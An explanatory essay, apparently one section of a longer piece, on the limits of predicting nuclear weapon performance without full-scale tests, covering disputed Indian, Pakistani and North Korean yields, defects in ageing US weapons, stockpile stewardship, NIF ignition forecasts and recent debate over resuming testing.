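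Santhanam's argument about craters is less convincing. He wrote that the fission bomb had yielded 25 kilotons and left a crater 25 metres across, and that a 50-kiloton explosion should have left one almost 70 metres across. If the width grows with the cube root of the yield, doubling the yield would widen the crater to only about 31 metres. Depth and rock also affect a crater's size. R. Chidambaram, who had headed India's Atomic Energy Commission in 1998, replied that the two devices were in different kinds of rock, and said he did not understand which scaling law Santhanam had used.

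Chidambaram also rejected the defence organisation's sensor data. According to The Hindu, he said that both organisations had measured ground movement near the explosion, and that specialists from the two groups had agreed to discard the defence organisation's readings because they contained anomalies. They kept the readings from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which had designed the device, because these had "the expected waveforms". Mainstream reports that the defence organisation's instrument did malfunction. Even so, it is risky to choose between instruments by which reading looks as expected, particularly when one purpose of the test is to find out whether the expectation was right.

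The two sides disagree about how the government resolved the dispute in 1998. *‘Fizzle’ claim for thermonuclear test refuted* (Varadarajan, 2009) cites a former official who said that BARC's experts had shown the other team's instruments to be faulty, and that radioactivity measurements had settled the argument. Santhanam recalled that neither side changed its mind. The national security adviser then held a voice vote at a meeting that included the heads of the armed services, and the government backed Chidambaram.

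The radioactivity should be the best evidence. BARC's scientists drilled into the rock and found sodium-22 and manganese-54, which fast neutrons from fusion produce much more readily than neutrons from fission do. They estimated that the thermonuclear device had a total yield of 50 ± 10 kilotons. Santhanam replied that a fission reactor also makes traces of these isotopes. Chidambaram said that the amounts were much larger than traces, and that the ratio of manganese-54 to a common fission product was many times higher than at the fission bomb's site.

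This is good evidence that some fusion took place, but not that the fusion stage worked. Chidambaram himself says the trigger was boosted, so it contained some fusion fuel and would have released fast neutrons even if the fusion stage had failed. The amount of each isotope is therefore crucial, but Toft complains that the published graphs have no numbers or units on their axes.

BARC's method also depends on the size of the cavity the explosion made. The scientists put its radius at 40 metres. If the estimated yield is proportional to the cavity's volume, a true radius of 35 metres would reduce an estimate of 50 kilotons to about 33.

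Even a correct yield would leave room for doubt about the design. P. K. Iyengar, another former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, accepted the official yield in 2000 but suspected that less than 10% of the fusion fuel had burned. In 2009 domain-b's *Pokhran row* reported that he now sided with Santhanam. Chidambaram replied that Iyengar could not calculate how efficiently the fuel had burned without knowing the design. Toft suggests that India may have deliberately tested a two-stage arrangement with very little fusion, in which case the experiment could have succeeded even though the announced yield was false.

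The fusion stage probably released much less energy than India announced, but the public evidence is not good enough to show why. A fizzle would not have been unusual for designers with so little experience. Arms Control Wonk (2009) notes that China successfully tested a thermonuclear weapon in its sixth test, but another fizzled in its seventh.

India's full-scale test did not settle the question even for everyone who worked on it, partly because India fired the devices together, which mixed their seismic signals. India also had no independent set of working instruments near the shafts to check BARC's. A superintelligence allowed only one full-scale test would need separate measurements of each stage, like those that helped Livermore find its mistake at Koon.

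### Pakistan's tests

Pakistan announced five simultaneous explosions on 28 May 1998 and a sixth two days later. Press reports, apparently based on official sources, gave yields of 40 to 45 kilotons for the first day's explosions and 12 to 18 kilotons for the sixth. Wallace estimated 9 to 12 kilotons and 4 to 6 kilotons respectively, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*.

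Pakistan's claimed yield of 40 kilotons for 28 May is hard to defend even with generous constants. UC San Diego's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests* gives a magnitude of 4.8 from stations in Kyrgyzstan, which corresponds to 3 kilotons under the Semipalatinsk formula and 12 under the Nevada formula. With *b* at 0.75, 40 kilotons would require *a* to be about 3.6, well below even Nevada's value. Soft rock or a large cavity around the devices could have weakened the waves, but it is simpler to suppose that Pakistan exaggerated the yield.

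Toft points out that Indian scientists' estimates of Pakistan's yields matched NORSAR's, although they rejected NORSAR's much lower estimates for India's own tests. She treats the match as support for NORSAR. It is suggestive, but the geology of the Indian and Pakistani test sites may differ.

The number of Pakistani devices is also uncertain, because simultaneous explosions can look like one on a distant seismogram. Six would have matched India's total, including the 1974 test, and Toft suspects that Pakistan may have adjusted its count for that reason. She still thinks Pakistan successfully exploded at least some fission devices. Pakistan did not claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb, so the dispute is mostly about the number of devices and their yields.

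### North Korea's six tests

North Korea reportedly told China to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons from its first test, on 9 October 2006. *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests* (Voytan, Lay and colleagues, 2019) put the yield at 1.4 kilotons, about a third of that. If 4 kilotons was the designers' real prediction, the device fizzled.

The table gives their preferred estimates for all six tests, along with the range of yields they found in earlier studies. The magnitudes are from the US Geological Survey.

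| Date | Magnitude | Earlier estimates (kt) | Voytan and colleagues (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | 0.5–2 | 1.4 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 1–10.5 | 5.0 |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 7.5–32.5 | 13.2 |
| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 2–24.4 | 11.2 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 3–115 | 18.8 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 30–300 | 250 |

Voytan and colleagues compared high-frequency waves from each earlier test with those from the 2017 test, which hundreds of stations had recorded clearly. They made the comparison one station at a time, so that the effects of the waves' path largely cancelled. This made a big difference for the 2006 test, because all 18 usable recordings came from a group of instruments in Australia that picks up unusually strong signals. In a simple comparison of averages, the 2017 waves were about 9 times as large as those of 2006, but at the stations that recorded both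 tests they were 35 times as large.

They also had to estimate each device's depth, since a deep explosion can produce the same waves as a smaller one nearer the surface. They worked out the depths from the shape of the mountain and the positions of the tunnel entrances, assuming that the tunnels sloped gently upwards. They then adjusted the yields until the calculated waves from each pair of tests matched.

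The results for North Korea's tests fit the constants *a* = 4.13 and *b* = 0.9, so neither the Semipalatinsk nor the Nevada formula works well across the whole series. The Nevada formula would give almost 870 kilotons for the 2017 test. But the new constants are not a true calibration, because nobody outside North Korea has an independent measurement of any of the yields. The estimates all depend on a reference value of 18.8 kilotons for the September 2016 test. If that value is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same direction, though the ratios between the yields are more reliable.

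For the 2017 test, one of their methods gave a range of 148 to 328 kilotons. The later *Source Characterization and Uncertainty Quantification of the North Korean Nuclear Tests 2006-2017* describes a different method, based on waves recorded closer to the site, and its results are consistent with earlier estimates. Seismologists are still improving the formulas that relate magnitude to yield. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derives a new one from Soviet explosions in several kinds of hard rock.

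North Korea said it had tested a hydrogen bomb in January 2016 and again in September 2017. The first claim is doubtful because the test's yield was 11 kilotons, which is normal for a fission bomb. The device could also have been a boosted weapon or a thermonuclear weapon whose second stage failed.

The 2017 claim is much more plausible. The yield was about 13 times that of the test a year earlier, which suggests a substantially different design. But a yield of 250 kilotons does not prove that the weapon had two stages, because single-stage bombs have produced more. The United States exploded a 500-kiloton fission bomb in 1952, and the Soviet layer cake released 400 kilotons the following year. Seismic waves carry almost no information about how much of the energy came from fusion, or whether the device was small enough for a missile. North Korea has not published the yield its designers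 expected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the explosion fell short of the planned yield, matched it or exceeded it.

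## Defects found in weapons already in service

North Korea's 2017 explosion showed that one device worked. A country that keeps nuclear weapons for decades also needs to know whether factory-made copies will work after years in storage, in extreme cold, or after a change of materials. American designers were sometimes wrong about this, even for designs that had passed their tests.

In the 1980s, scientists at Livermore argued publicly about what these mistakes implied. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, listed 15 designs that had needed further full-scale tests, nearly all of them after entering service, and concluded that testing had to continue. Their colleague Ray Kidder, a former weapons designer, thought these cases had almost no bearing on the weapons the United States had by then.

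### How a proven weapon can go wrong

As a nuclear weapon ages, its conventional explosive can decompose, its metal can corrode, and its radioactive material gradually decays into other elements. Physicists can measure the rate of decay very accurately, but Miller and colleagues say it is much harder to work out how the decay affects the explosion.

Modern weapons often use an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, which also makes it harder to set off on purpose. Designers therefore worry about how it behaves in the extreme heat and cold a weapon might be exposed to.

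Small production changes are hard to avoid. Suppliers go out of business, new health rules ban a material, and two batches of the same explosive are never quite identical. Factory workers also learn to fill gaps in the written specifications, and that knowledge can be lost when they leave. Stockpiling the original ingredients does not always help, because some of them spoil. The raw materials for one part of a submarine warhead changed noticeably after two years, even when refrigerated.

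Stricter safety requirements can force designers to alter a weapon design that they know works. They have to do this if they want to give the weapon a safer explosive, or if they discover that it isn't "one-point safe". A weapon is one-point safe if its conventional explosive can go off accidentally at a single point without causing a significant nuclear yield.

Most such changes are harmless if the weapon has plenty of margin. But *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) says that almost all the known reliability problems concerned the fission stage, where a modest loss of yield can take a weapon over the cliff that JASON described.

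Miller and colleagues explain that first tests of new designs usually succeeded because the designers had deliberately included generous margins. After the first test, designers often used up some of the margin to make the weapon lighter or to add safety features, and the yield sometimes fell short. The good record of predictions for first tests is therefore partly due to cautious design.

### The moratorium of 1958–61

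The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed.

Before the testing moratorium, American weapons had rarely stayed in service long enough for ageing to cause problems. The 11 designs retired by 1958 had lasted less than four and a half years on average. Seven new designs entered service during the moratorium. When testing resumed, the laboratories realised that four of the 24 designs then in service had problems that only further tests could resolve. Five of the ten designs deployed over the next few years also had such problems.

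The most widespread problem was radioactive ageing. Los Alamos fired an old B43 bomb to see whether it could keep the design in service longer, and got only half the expected yield. Livermore had the same result with an aged W45, a warhead for a naval missile, and needed five tests to establish its yields and work out how to maintain it. Seven designs turned out to be sensitive to this kind of ageing. The laboratories dealt with it mainly through better maintenance, but without the tests they might have left weapons in service after they had stopped working properly.

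The moratorium also interfered with safety work. Livermore could not carry out the tests it needed to make the W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, inherently one-point safe, so it added a mechanical safety device. The device later corroded and failed to finish arming in many of the warheads the laboratory sampled, so a large and growing share of the W47s would have been duds. Livermore replaced the fission stage with one it knew to be safe and tested the new combination.

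The laboratories solved some safety problems without a full-scale test. During the moratorium, a closer look at the data showed that safety tests of the B28 bomb had not covered the worst case. The Strategic Air Command suspended its missions with the bomb in Europe, and the laboratory switched production to a safer design, relying on data from an earlier explosion. Von Hippel and colleagues add that the United States also investigated safety during these years with experiments whose nuclear yield was less than a kilogram of TNT.

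These problems don't all support the same conclusion. The laboratory found the corrosion in the W47 by examining warheads, but Los Alamos discovered the aged B43's loss of yield only when it exploded one. Several of the affected weapons had also entered service while their designers could not test them, so their failures may be better evidence about the risk of deploying untested designs than about how tested designs age.

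### Rosengren, Kidder and the two Livermore reports

In 1983 Jack Rosengren, another former weapons designer, published an unclassified study, "Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze". He used past defects to argue that a test ban would severely weaken the country's ability to keep its weapons reliable. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, took a similar view. Physics Today (1983) quoted him as saying that the credibility of the American deterrent "cannot be assured for long without nuclear testing".

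In 1986 Kidder finished *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*, which went through Rosengren's examples. Rosengren defended his study, and Kidder (1987) replied in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*. He argued that nobody had needed a nuclear test to find or fix the problems with three warheads, the W56, W58 and W68. Three others, the W45, W47 and W52, had not been tested enough before they entered service. In his view, none of the six was evidence that a thoroughly tested weapon would need more nuclear tests.

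In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore to let Kidder study the question. According to *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium* (Marsh 1993), the laboratory agreed only if it could submit a second report. Livermore produced both reports that October, and they reached opposite conclusions. Kidder's, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, found that the well-known defects had "little if any relevance" to the weapons in service in 1987.

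Miller and colleagues objected to the phrase "thoroughly tested". A typical design had fewer than ten full-scale tests in its lifetime, too few to cover every temperature, age and storage history. They pointed out that experts had considered each weapon that later had problems adequately tested when it entered service.

They have a point, since it is easy to call a test programme inadequate after a defect has appeared. But a laboratory can apply Kidder's standard in advance by choosing to test the version it will deploy, and to test it cold and artificially aged. By 1987 the American laboratories were doing much more of this than in 1962.

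### What the list of 15 designs shows

In a 1987 report, Miller, Brown and a colleague wrote that a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests to resolve problems, and that testing had also identified the problem in three-quarters of those cases. The three-quarters figure is doubtful. A year earlier, Brown had claimed only that 75% were "discovered and/or corrected" by testing, which would include problems that inspectors had found. In the 1987 report, they credited tests with finding problems in only three of Livermore's six designs.

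The list also makes the problems look more numerous than they were, because seven of the 15 designs shared the same radioactive ageing problem. Livermore had knowingly deployed another of the 15, the W79, with a simpler design than it wanted, because nobody had worked out how to make one of the parts. A better measure of surprise is the number of designs that gave disappointing yields in test explosions, and Miller and colleagues describe seven of those.

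| Design | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W45 | Aged | Half the expected yield |
| B43 | Aged | Half the expected yield |
| W52 | New explosive | A fraction of the expected yield |
| W80 | Cold | A small fraction of the expected yield from the fission stage |
| B61 | Cold | A similar but milder problem |
| W68 | Rebuilt with a new explosive and other new materials | Lower than expected but acceptable |
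| W84 | Production model, slightly aged | Lower than expected |

The two laboratories had introduced 41 designs since 1958, so about one in six produced such a surprise. The true rate could be higher, because they did not test every design under difficult conditions.

Testing was also a poor way to look for occasional faults. Suppose that a fault affects a fraction *p* of the warheads of one design. The probability that *n* randomly chosen warheads all work is

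(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 10% of a design's warheads, the laboratory must explode 29 of them to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The United States had 28 designs in 1987, so checking them all this way would have taken 812 explosions, or about 40 years at the testing rate of the time. Five tests can reliably reveal only a fault that affects about half of a design's warheads or more, as radioactive ageing does.

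Laboratories found most problems by taking weapons apart and doing non-nuclear tests. Von Hippel and colleagues report that the government justified only eight nuclear tests between 1970 and 1985 as necessary to correct defects. They estimate that a similar number measured how serious a defect was, so about one of the roughly 20 tests each year was for reliability. Miller and colleagues agree that engineers fixed most defects without a nuclear test, but argue that they could do this only because years of testing had trained their judgement.

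### The W68, the W52 and the W80

The W68, the warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile, is the example that best supports Kidder's argument. Routine inspection showed that its explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators. Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive, which it had already tested in a version of the W68 during the original development. In Kidder's view, engineers had found and fixed this defect without needing a nuclear explosion.

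Miller and colleagues emphasise that when Livermore then exploded a rebuilt warhead under simulated extreme conditions, the yield was lower than the designers had expected. They could not explain the shortfall. It might have come from the explosive, from other materials they had replaced because the suppliers had closed, or from both. The yield was still acceptable, but the laboratory used the result to argue against the Navy's request to relax the maintenance schedule.

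Kidder was right that the repair worked. Without the test, the Navy would have had a usable warhead but overestimated its yield. But the designers had not predicted the loss, so they could not have been sure beforehand that it would be small. The W84, a cruise missile warhead, had an equally puzzling shortfall only three years after its designers confirmed the yield of the final development version. The known differences between the two versions were too small to explain it.

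The W52, the warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, was a much worse failure. In 1959 two accidental explosions killed six people at Los Alamos and showed that the warhead's conventional explosive was dangerously easy to set off. The designers switched to a safer, somewhat less energetic explosive. Because of the moratorium, they could check the change only with calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were so confident in the results that they did not test the new version as soon as the moratorium ended, and the W52 entered service in April 1962. When they exploded one, its yield was too low to be militarily acceptable. They redesigned it and tested it successfully within three months.

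Both sides accept this history. Kidder considered the W52 inadequately tested, which seems the better description, because nobody had ever exploded the version in service. We can therefore learn little from it about whether a proven weapon stays reliable. But it is good evidence for the narrower claim by Miller and colleagues that experts with calculations and non-nuclear experiments could be confidently wrong about an apparently moderate change, though the computers of 1960 were very limited.

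That excuse is weaker for the W80, an air-launched cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos developed about two decades later. It had done well in earlier nuclear tests, and non-nuclear experiments at its lowest operating temperature had shown no problem. Just before deployment, Los Alamos exploded one at that temperature. The fission stage released too little energy to ignite the fusion stage. Miller and colleagues call the result "a complete surprise". The laboratory changed the design, and a second cold test succeeded. But in 1987 designers still could not reproduce the failure in a simulation based only on the underlying physics.

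Los Alamos found the W80's defect before deployment, so the case does not show that weapons already in service need regular test explosions. By Kidder's reasoning, the corrected warhead was better proven than before. I think the evidence favours him on the upkeep of an existing arsenal. Inspection could find many of the later defects, the worst surprises involved weapons that nobody had tested in the relevant condition, and the W68 and W84 both still worked despite their unexplained losses.

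Miller and colleagues have the stronger case on prediction. The designers they describe had extensive data from exploding closely related devices, and still missed the effects of cold, age and a new explosive. A superintelligence working without full-scale tests would start with even less data, because it would have no proven version of its design to copy or compare with. It could reduce the risk by adding margin. Miller and colleagues thought the country could make its weapons less dependent on testing by accepting larger and heavier ones.

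How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the weapon has to do. In 1990 the Department of Energy concluded that factories could probably remake most existing weapons, but that any design long out of production would need at least one nuclear test before the department could certify it. Three years later, after the United States had stopped testing, Marsh judged in a paper for the Navy that the country could keep its weapons reliable indefinitely without explosions. He noted that to "certify" a weapon meant specifying its yield to within a small range. That is a much stricter requirement than confidence that it will produce a large explosion.

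## What simulation can predict without new tests

The United States has not carried out a full-scale nuclear test since before Marsh's paper. The last one was Divider, an underground explosion in Nevada on 23 September 1992. *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021) counts it as the country's 1,054th test, a total 24 higher than the Arms Control Association's because it includes 24 joint tests with Britain. Since Divider, the laboratories have had to judge their weapons from simulations, smaller experiments and the results of earlier full-scale tests.

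### Stockpile stewardship

The government calls this work stockpile stewardship. Engineers inspect weapons for signs of ageing. Physicists measure how age has changed the materials, and use X-rays to photograph parts of a weapon as conventional explosives compress them. They then use the results in simulations to predict whether the weapon would still work.

To decide whether a change matters, the laboratories compare the margin *M*, which is the gap between a predicted value and the lowest acceptable one, with the uncertainty *U* in the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fission stage must release 100 units of energy to ignite the fusion stage, and that the code predicts 130 with an uncertainty of 15. Then

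*M* / *U* = (130 − 100) / 15 = 2

If ageing lowers the prediction to 120 and physicists' poor understanding of it raises the uncertainty to 25, the ratio falls to 0.8, and the weapon might fail. Inspections and experiments help mainly by reducing *U*. Engineers have also increased *M* where they could. The method's weakness is that *U* covers only the errors somebody has thought of.

Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia (which is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts) tell the president whether they need a full-scale test. The commander of the country's nuclear forces gives a separate opinion. Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's weapons, and internal red teams look for mistakes. So far the answer has always been that no test is necessary.

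Mark Schneider, an analyst who wants the United States to resume testing, has compared this to putting an aircraft into service without ever flying it. George Miller, who led the 1987 report to Congress and later became Livermore's director, replies in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that full-scale tests never proved reliability in that way either. He points out that the laboratories exploded too few weapons for meaningful statistics and hardly ever tested one as the military would have used it. He writes that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests", because experts certified them, using tests as one kind of evidence.

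Miller's opinion is interesting partly because he changed his mind. In March 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for tighter limits on testing. But he also helped create the stewardship programme, so he has some reason to think well of it. In *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail*, Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2021) oppose a return to testing but see a conflict of interest in the laboratories certifying their own weapons. They recommend a permanent, independent review body.

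Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would fix it, because they would probably succeed and make the designers even more confident. The old test programme kept designers humble because they tried difficult things and sometimes failed.

### Checking new codes against old explosions

By Miller's figures, the laboratories' supercomputers are about ten million times as powerful as they were 30 years ago. This buys less detail than it might seem to. Halving the width of every cell in a three-dimensional simulation takes eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so it needs 16 times as much computing. If the laboratories spent the whole improvement on smaller cells, the cells would be narrower by a factor of

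(10⁷)^(1/4) ≈ 56

In practice they have also used it to move from two dimensions to three and to include physics that the old computers could not handle.

The codes also need less tuning than they did in the testing era, when designers adjusted a code to match individual tests and often needed different adjustments for tests of the same family of designs. Miller reports that a modern code can match the tests of a whole category, such as all the weapons whose explosive is hard to set off by accident, often without significant changes to the adjustments. No single approach can yet reproduce every American test.

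Tuning can hide a mistake for a long time. Livermore developed its first two-dimensional weapon simulations in the 1960s, and when physicists compared them with real tests, the explosions appeared to violate the conservation of energy. Something was wrong with the physics in the codes or with how people interpreted the data. Livermore called this the energy balance problem. It lasted about five decades, and physicists solved it only after testing had stopped, through better theory, better simulations and laboratory experiments. Miller does not describe the solution, and the government keeps most of the programme's successes secret.

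About three decades of further explosions had shown that something was wrong, but not what. More of the same tests might not have helped, because instruments outside an exploding weapon can record very little of what happens inside. But a designer with the same codes and no test data would not have known there was a problem.

Matching an old test is also easier than predicting a new one, because the physicists already know the answer. Even if they never tune the code deliberately, they are more likely to look for a mistake when a simulation disagrees with the data than when it agrees. Every modern recalculation therefore calls for some caution, including the one that found only a small role for lithium-7 in Castle Bravo. In a fairer trial, the code's developers would predict the results of some old tests without having seen them.

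Miller says that many of the old anomalies now have explanations, but he doesn't give figures for the errors that remain or say whether the explained anomalies include the W80's failure in the cold.

Don Haynes, who runs Los Alamos National Laboratory's office for work in Nevada, spent years running simulation codes and learned "how easily they can yield incorrect results". In a 2025 magazine from the laboratory, he warns that a weapon's many parts can interact in ways that studying them separately would not reveal. He wants experiments to be as close as possible to real conditions, so that the codes have less to extrapolate. The laboratories still use data from the 928 tests in Nevada, and they carry out subcritical experiments in tunnels about 1,000 feet under the desert. But the subcritical experiments cannot check the codes' predictions of what happens once a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining.

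### Modified designs and new ones

Nearly everything the laboratories have certified since 1992 closely resembles a design they had already exploded. Miller compares the refurbished warheads to "a refurbished 1980's Chevrolet". Predicting how such a weapon will behave is mostly interpolation, which means estimating a value between or very near known results. A new kind of weapon requires extrapolation, which is much riskier even when a code fits all the existing data.

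A made-up example shows why. Let *x* be some feature of a design, and suppose that designers have tested it at 0, 1 and 2. Here are two formulas for the yield:

*Y*₁ = 10 + *x*

*Y*₂ = 10 + *x* + ½ *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

Both formulas give exactly the same yields for the three tested designs. At *x* = 1.5, between two of the tests, they differ by less than 2%. At *x* = 4, the first gives 14 and the second gives 26. A designer can't choose between them from the three tests alone and would need a sound physical argument or another measurement.

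Miller saw something like this in 1974, when he joined the team designing the fusion stage of a bomb called the B77. The design relied on new concepts that Livermore's design tools could not yet handle, and it did not perform as expected. He then took over the group, which designed, built and successfully tested a replacement in about four months. He attributes the speed partly to having design tools suited to the risks the team was taking.

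He regards stewardship as valid only for changes that are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and have enough margin. The laboratories are now beginning to consider weapons that fall between his Chevrolet and a wholly new concept, with much the same size, weight and yield as older weapons but some different physical details.

Official reviewers have been more willing to forgo tests for old designs than for new ones. In 1994 JASON concluded that the United States did not need even very small nuclear explosions to maintain its existing weapons, provided that it had a strong stewardship programme. That conclusion did not cover new designs. In the following decade the laboratories proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they intended to put into service without a full-scale test. It was supposed to have generous margins and stay close to designs that had already been tested.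 JASON reviewed the plan in 2007 and found that certification was not yet assured and that the designers needed to do more work on how the warhead might fail. Congress then stopped the funding, so nobody found out whether more work would have been enough.

Frankel and colleagues, whose study was not a government review, are more optimistic about simple designs. They think the United States could probably develop these without testing, along with designs that it tested long ago but never deployed. They argue that even a specialised new weapon would not need a test for years. This seems reasonable for a country with the American archive, but it is little evidence of what a designer without that archive could do.

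The same study describes surprises in military equipment that the Defense Department exposed to underground explosions. A senior official told two of its authors in the 1980s that every major system had produced a surprise the first time it was tested. In one case the heat shield of the Mk 12, a vehicle that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, failed in a way that the pre-test analysis had missed. Calculation sometimes revealed a problem first, however. In the early 1980s Gerry Gurtman calculated that low-energy X-rays from a nuclear explosion could damage satellites, and laboratory X-ray sources confirmed this before full-scale tests did.

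### The missed ignition forecast

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Livermore, is a better public test of prediction than any weapon. Its 192 beams compress a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium until the fuel fuses. At NIF, ignition means that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. The physics overlaps with that of weapons, but the results are mostly public, so anyone can check the forecasts against them.

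The early forecasts were too hopeful. In 1997 a National Academy of Sciences report said that ignition appeared likely. Miller, citing the physicist John Lindl, adds that its authors privately put the chance at 50%. Livermore finished the laser in 2009. The lab's simulations indicated that the planned experiments could achieve ignition, and it began a campaign to do so by the end of September 2012.

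The campaign failed by a wide margin. Its best shots released a few thousand joules of fusion energy from well over a million joules of laser light, yet the pressure at the centre of the fuel was only about two to three times too low. As with a weapon near a cliff, a moderate error in the conditions made an enormous difference to the energy released.

The capsules had collapsed unevenly, and some of the shell had mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Later experiments showed that the thin membrane holding the capsule in place also disturbed the implosion more than the designers had expected. The physicists had known about some of these risks but underestimated them. Even with powerful computers and decades of experience with smaller lasers, the campaign did not predict behavior in a new regime correctly at the first attempt.

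NIF is in one way a harsher test than a bomb. The laser had barely enough energy for ignition, so its designers could not add a large margin, as weapon designers can if they accept a heavier weapon. But NIF's physicists could keep trying. They measured what had gone wrong, changed the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable, and later replaced the plastic capsules with diamond ones. In August 2021 a shot released about 70% as much energy as the laser delivered. The best attempt to repeat it released only about half as much energy as that shot, because small differences between capsules and laser pulses still had large effects.

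### Predicting the 2022 shot

On 5 December 2022 NIF achieved ignition, releasing 3.15 million joules from about 2.1 million joules of laser light. This time the physicists had made a quantitative forecast. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that their model had given the shot about a 74% chance of ignition.

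Their model still depended on the physics codes. The physicists ran large numbers of simulations with different assumptions about the flaws that might spoil an implosion, then trained a deep neural network to approximate those simulations quickly. They compared the approximation with earlier shots to find which combinations of flaws could explain the results. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, a 2023 conference abstract, adds that the method also takes account of expert opinion, changes in the design and variation from shot to shot.

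If *θ* stands for the unknown flaws, *D* for the data from earlier shots and *d* for the new design, the forecast for the fusion energy *y* is

*p*(*y* | *D*, *d*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *θ*, *d*) *p*(*θ* | *D*) d*θ*

The first term under the integral describes how much energy the new design would release with a given set of flaws. The second describes how plausible that set of flaws is, given the earlier shots. Adding up the results for every possible set of flaws gives a probability for each energy, and the chance of ignition is the total probability of energies above the laser's.

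Physicists needed the earlier shots because they could not observe or calculate all the flaws directly. University of Rochester physicists have also used statistical models to account for differences between simulations and experiments at Omega, a laser with about a sixtieth of NIF's energy. These differences come from limited measurements as well as complicated physics, so a more powerful computer would not eliminate them by itself.

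Accounts of the 2022 forecast don't quite agree. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, the abstract of a talk, puts the chance of ignition at around 50% a week before the shot, but still much higher than for any previous design. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) calls it a high probability, which doesn't settle the difference. The two estimates may come from different versions of the analysis.

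The result cannot show which number was better. If one forecaster says 74% and another says 50%, a single success favours the first by only

0.74 / 0.50 ≈ 1.5

to one. To find out whether the model's probabilities are reliable, physicists would have to compare many forecasts with their results, including the failures.

The forecast was still an achievement, because the physicists made it beforehand and no earlier shot had ignited. But the design was a modified version of one they had already fired several times, with only slightly more laser energy. The 2012 forecast was closer to the kind a weapon designer has to make for a new concept. A superintelligence could presumably build a better statistical model from the same shots, but it would still need shots to train the model on.

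### Prospero and AI at the laboratories

Los Alamos National Laboratory is now trying to use AI to come up with new fusion experiments as well as to forecast their results. In summer 2026 it described Prospero, a large language model for laser fusion that it had trained with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Language models learn mainly from text, so Prospero works quite differently from the model that forecast ignition.

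The team, led by the physicist Radha Bahukutumbi, gave Prospero 1.3 million documents containing fusion research and data, and tested it on questions from the laboratory's fusion experts. NVIDIA then used another language model to write 33,000 more questions and picked 600 at random, which the experts reduced to 450 for a further test. Bahukutumbi says the results confirmed that Prospero had learned about fusion without losing its knowledge of basic science, but the article gives no scores.

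Answering questions is a limited test of prediction, because the answers may already be in the documents. The team's next major goal is to feed Prospero data from real experiments. Eventually they want it to design a new experiment for scientists to carry out, and then to improve on the result. If Prospero recorded its expected result each time, the experiments would test its predictions fairly well. Bahukutumbi still sees it as an assistant to human experts, who have to "keep it honest".

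Prospero's published work is about laser fusion rather than complete weapons, although she chose the problem partly because the results would be relevant to the laboratory's national security work. Nothing published about Prospero shows that it can certify a warhead or replace the old test data.

### The testing moratorium since October 2025

The United States may eventually stop relying on old tests. In a passage the Hoover Institution quotes from his October 2025 message, President Trump gave other countries' testing programmes as the reason for his order to test "on an equal basis". Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, suggested in his *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump’s Remarks* that the likely comparison was with Russia's recent tests of missiles and other delivery systems, because neither Russia nor China had exploded a nuclear weapon since the 1990s.

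The administration later gave a different explanation. In a February speech quoted in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider 2026), Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests with a nuclear yield. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that American officials also accused China of hiding one such test by muffling its seismic waves, a technique called decoupling. Frankel and colleagues estimate that decoupling could reduce the seismic signal about seventyfold if the explosion takes place in a large enough cavity.

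The Chinese test is alleged to have taken place at Lop Nur in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the available seismic data inconclusive and says nobody has independently confirmed the American accusations. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia and China deny them. A very small explosion can be hard to tell from an earthquake or a chemical blast, and inspectors cannot demand to visit the site because the test ban treaty is not in force. Nine of the countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so.

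*Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that another State Department official defended preparations for explosive testing in August 2026. Russia has threatened to respond in kind. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, says President Putin has reportedly asked for options for resuming tests. But in October 2026 the moratorium was still holding, and no country was openly violating the treaty.

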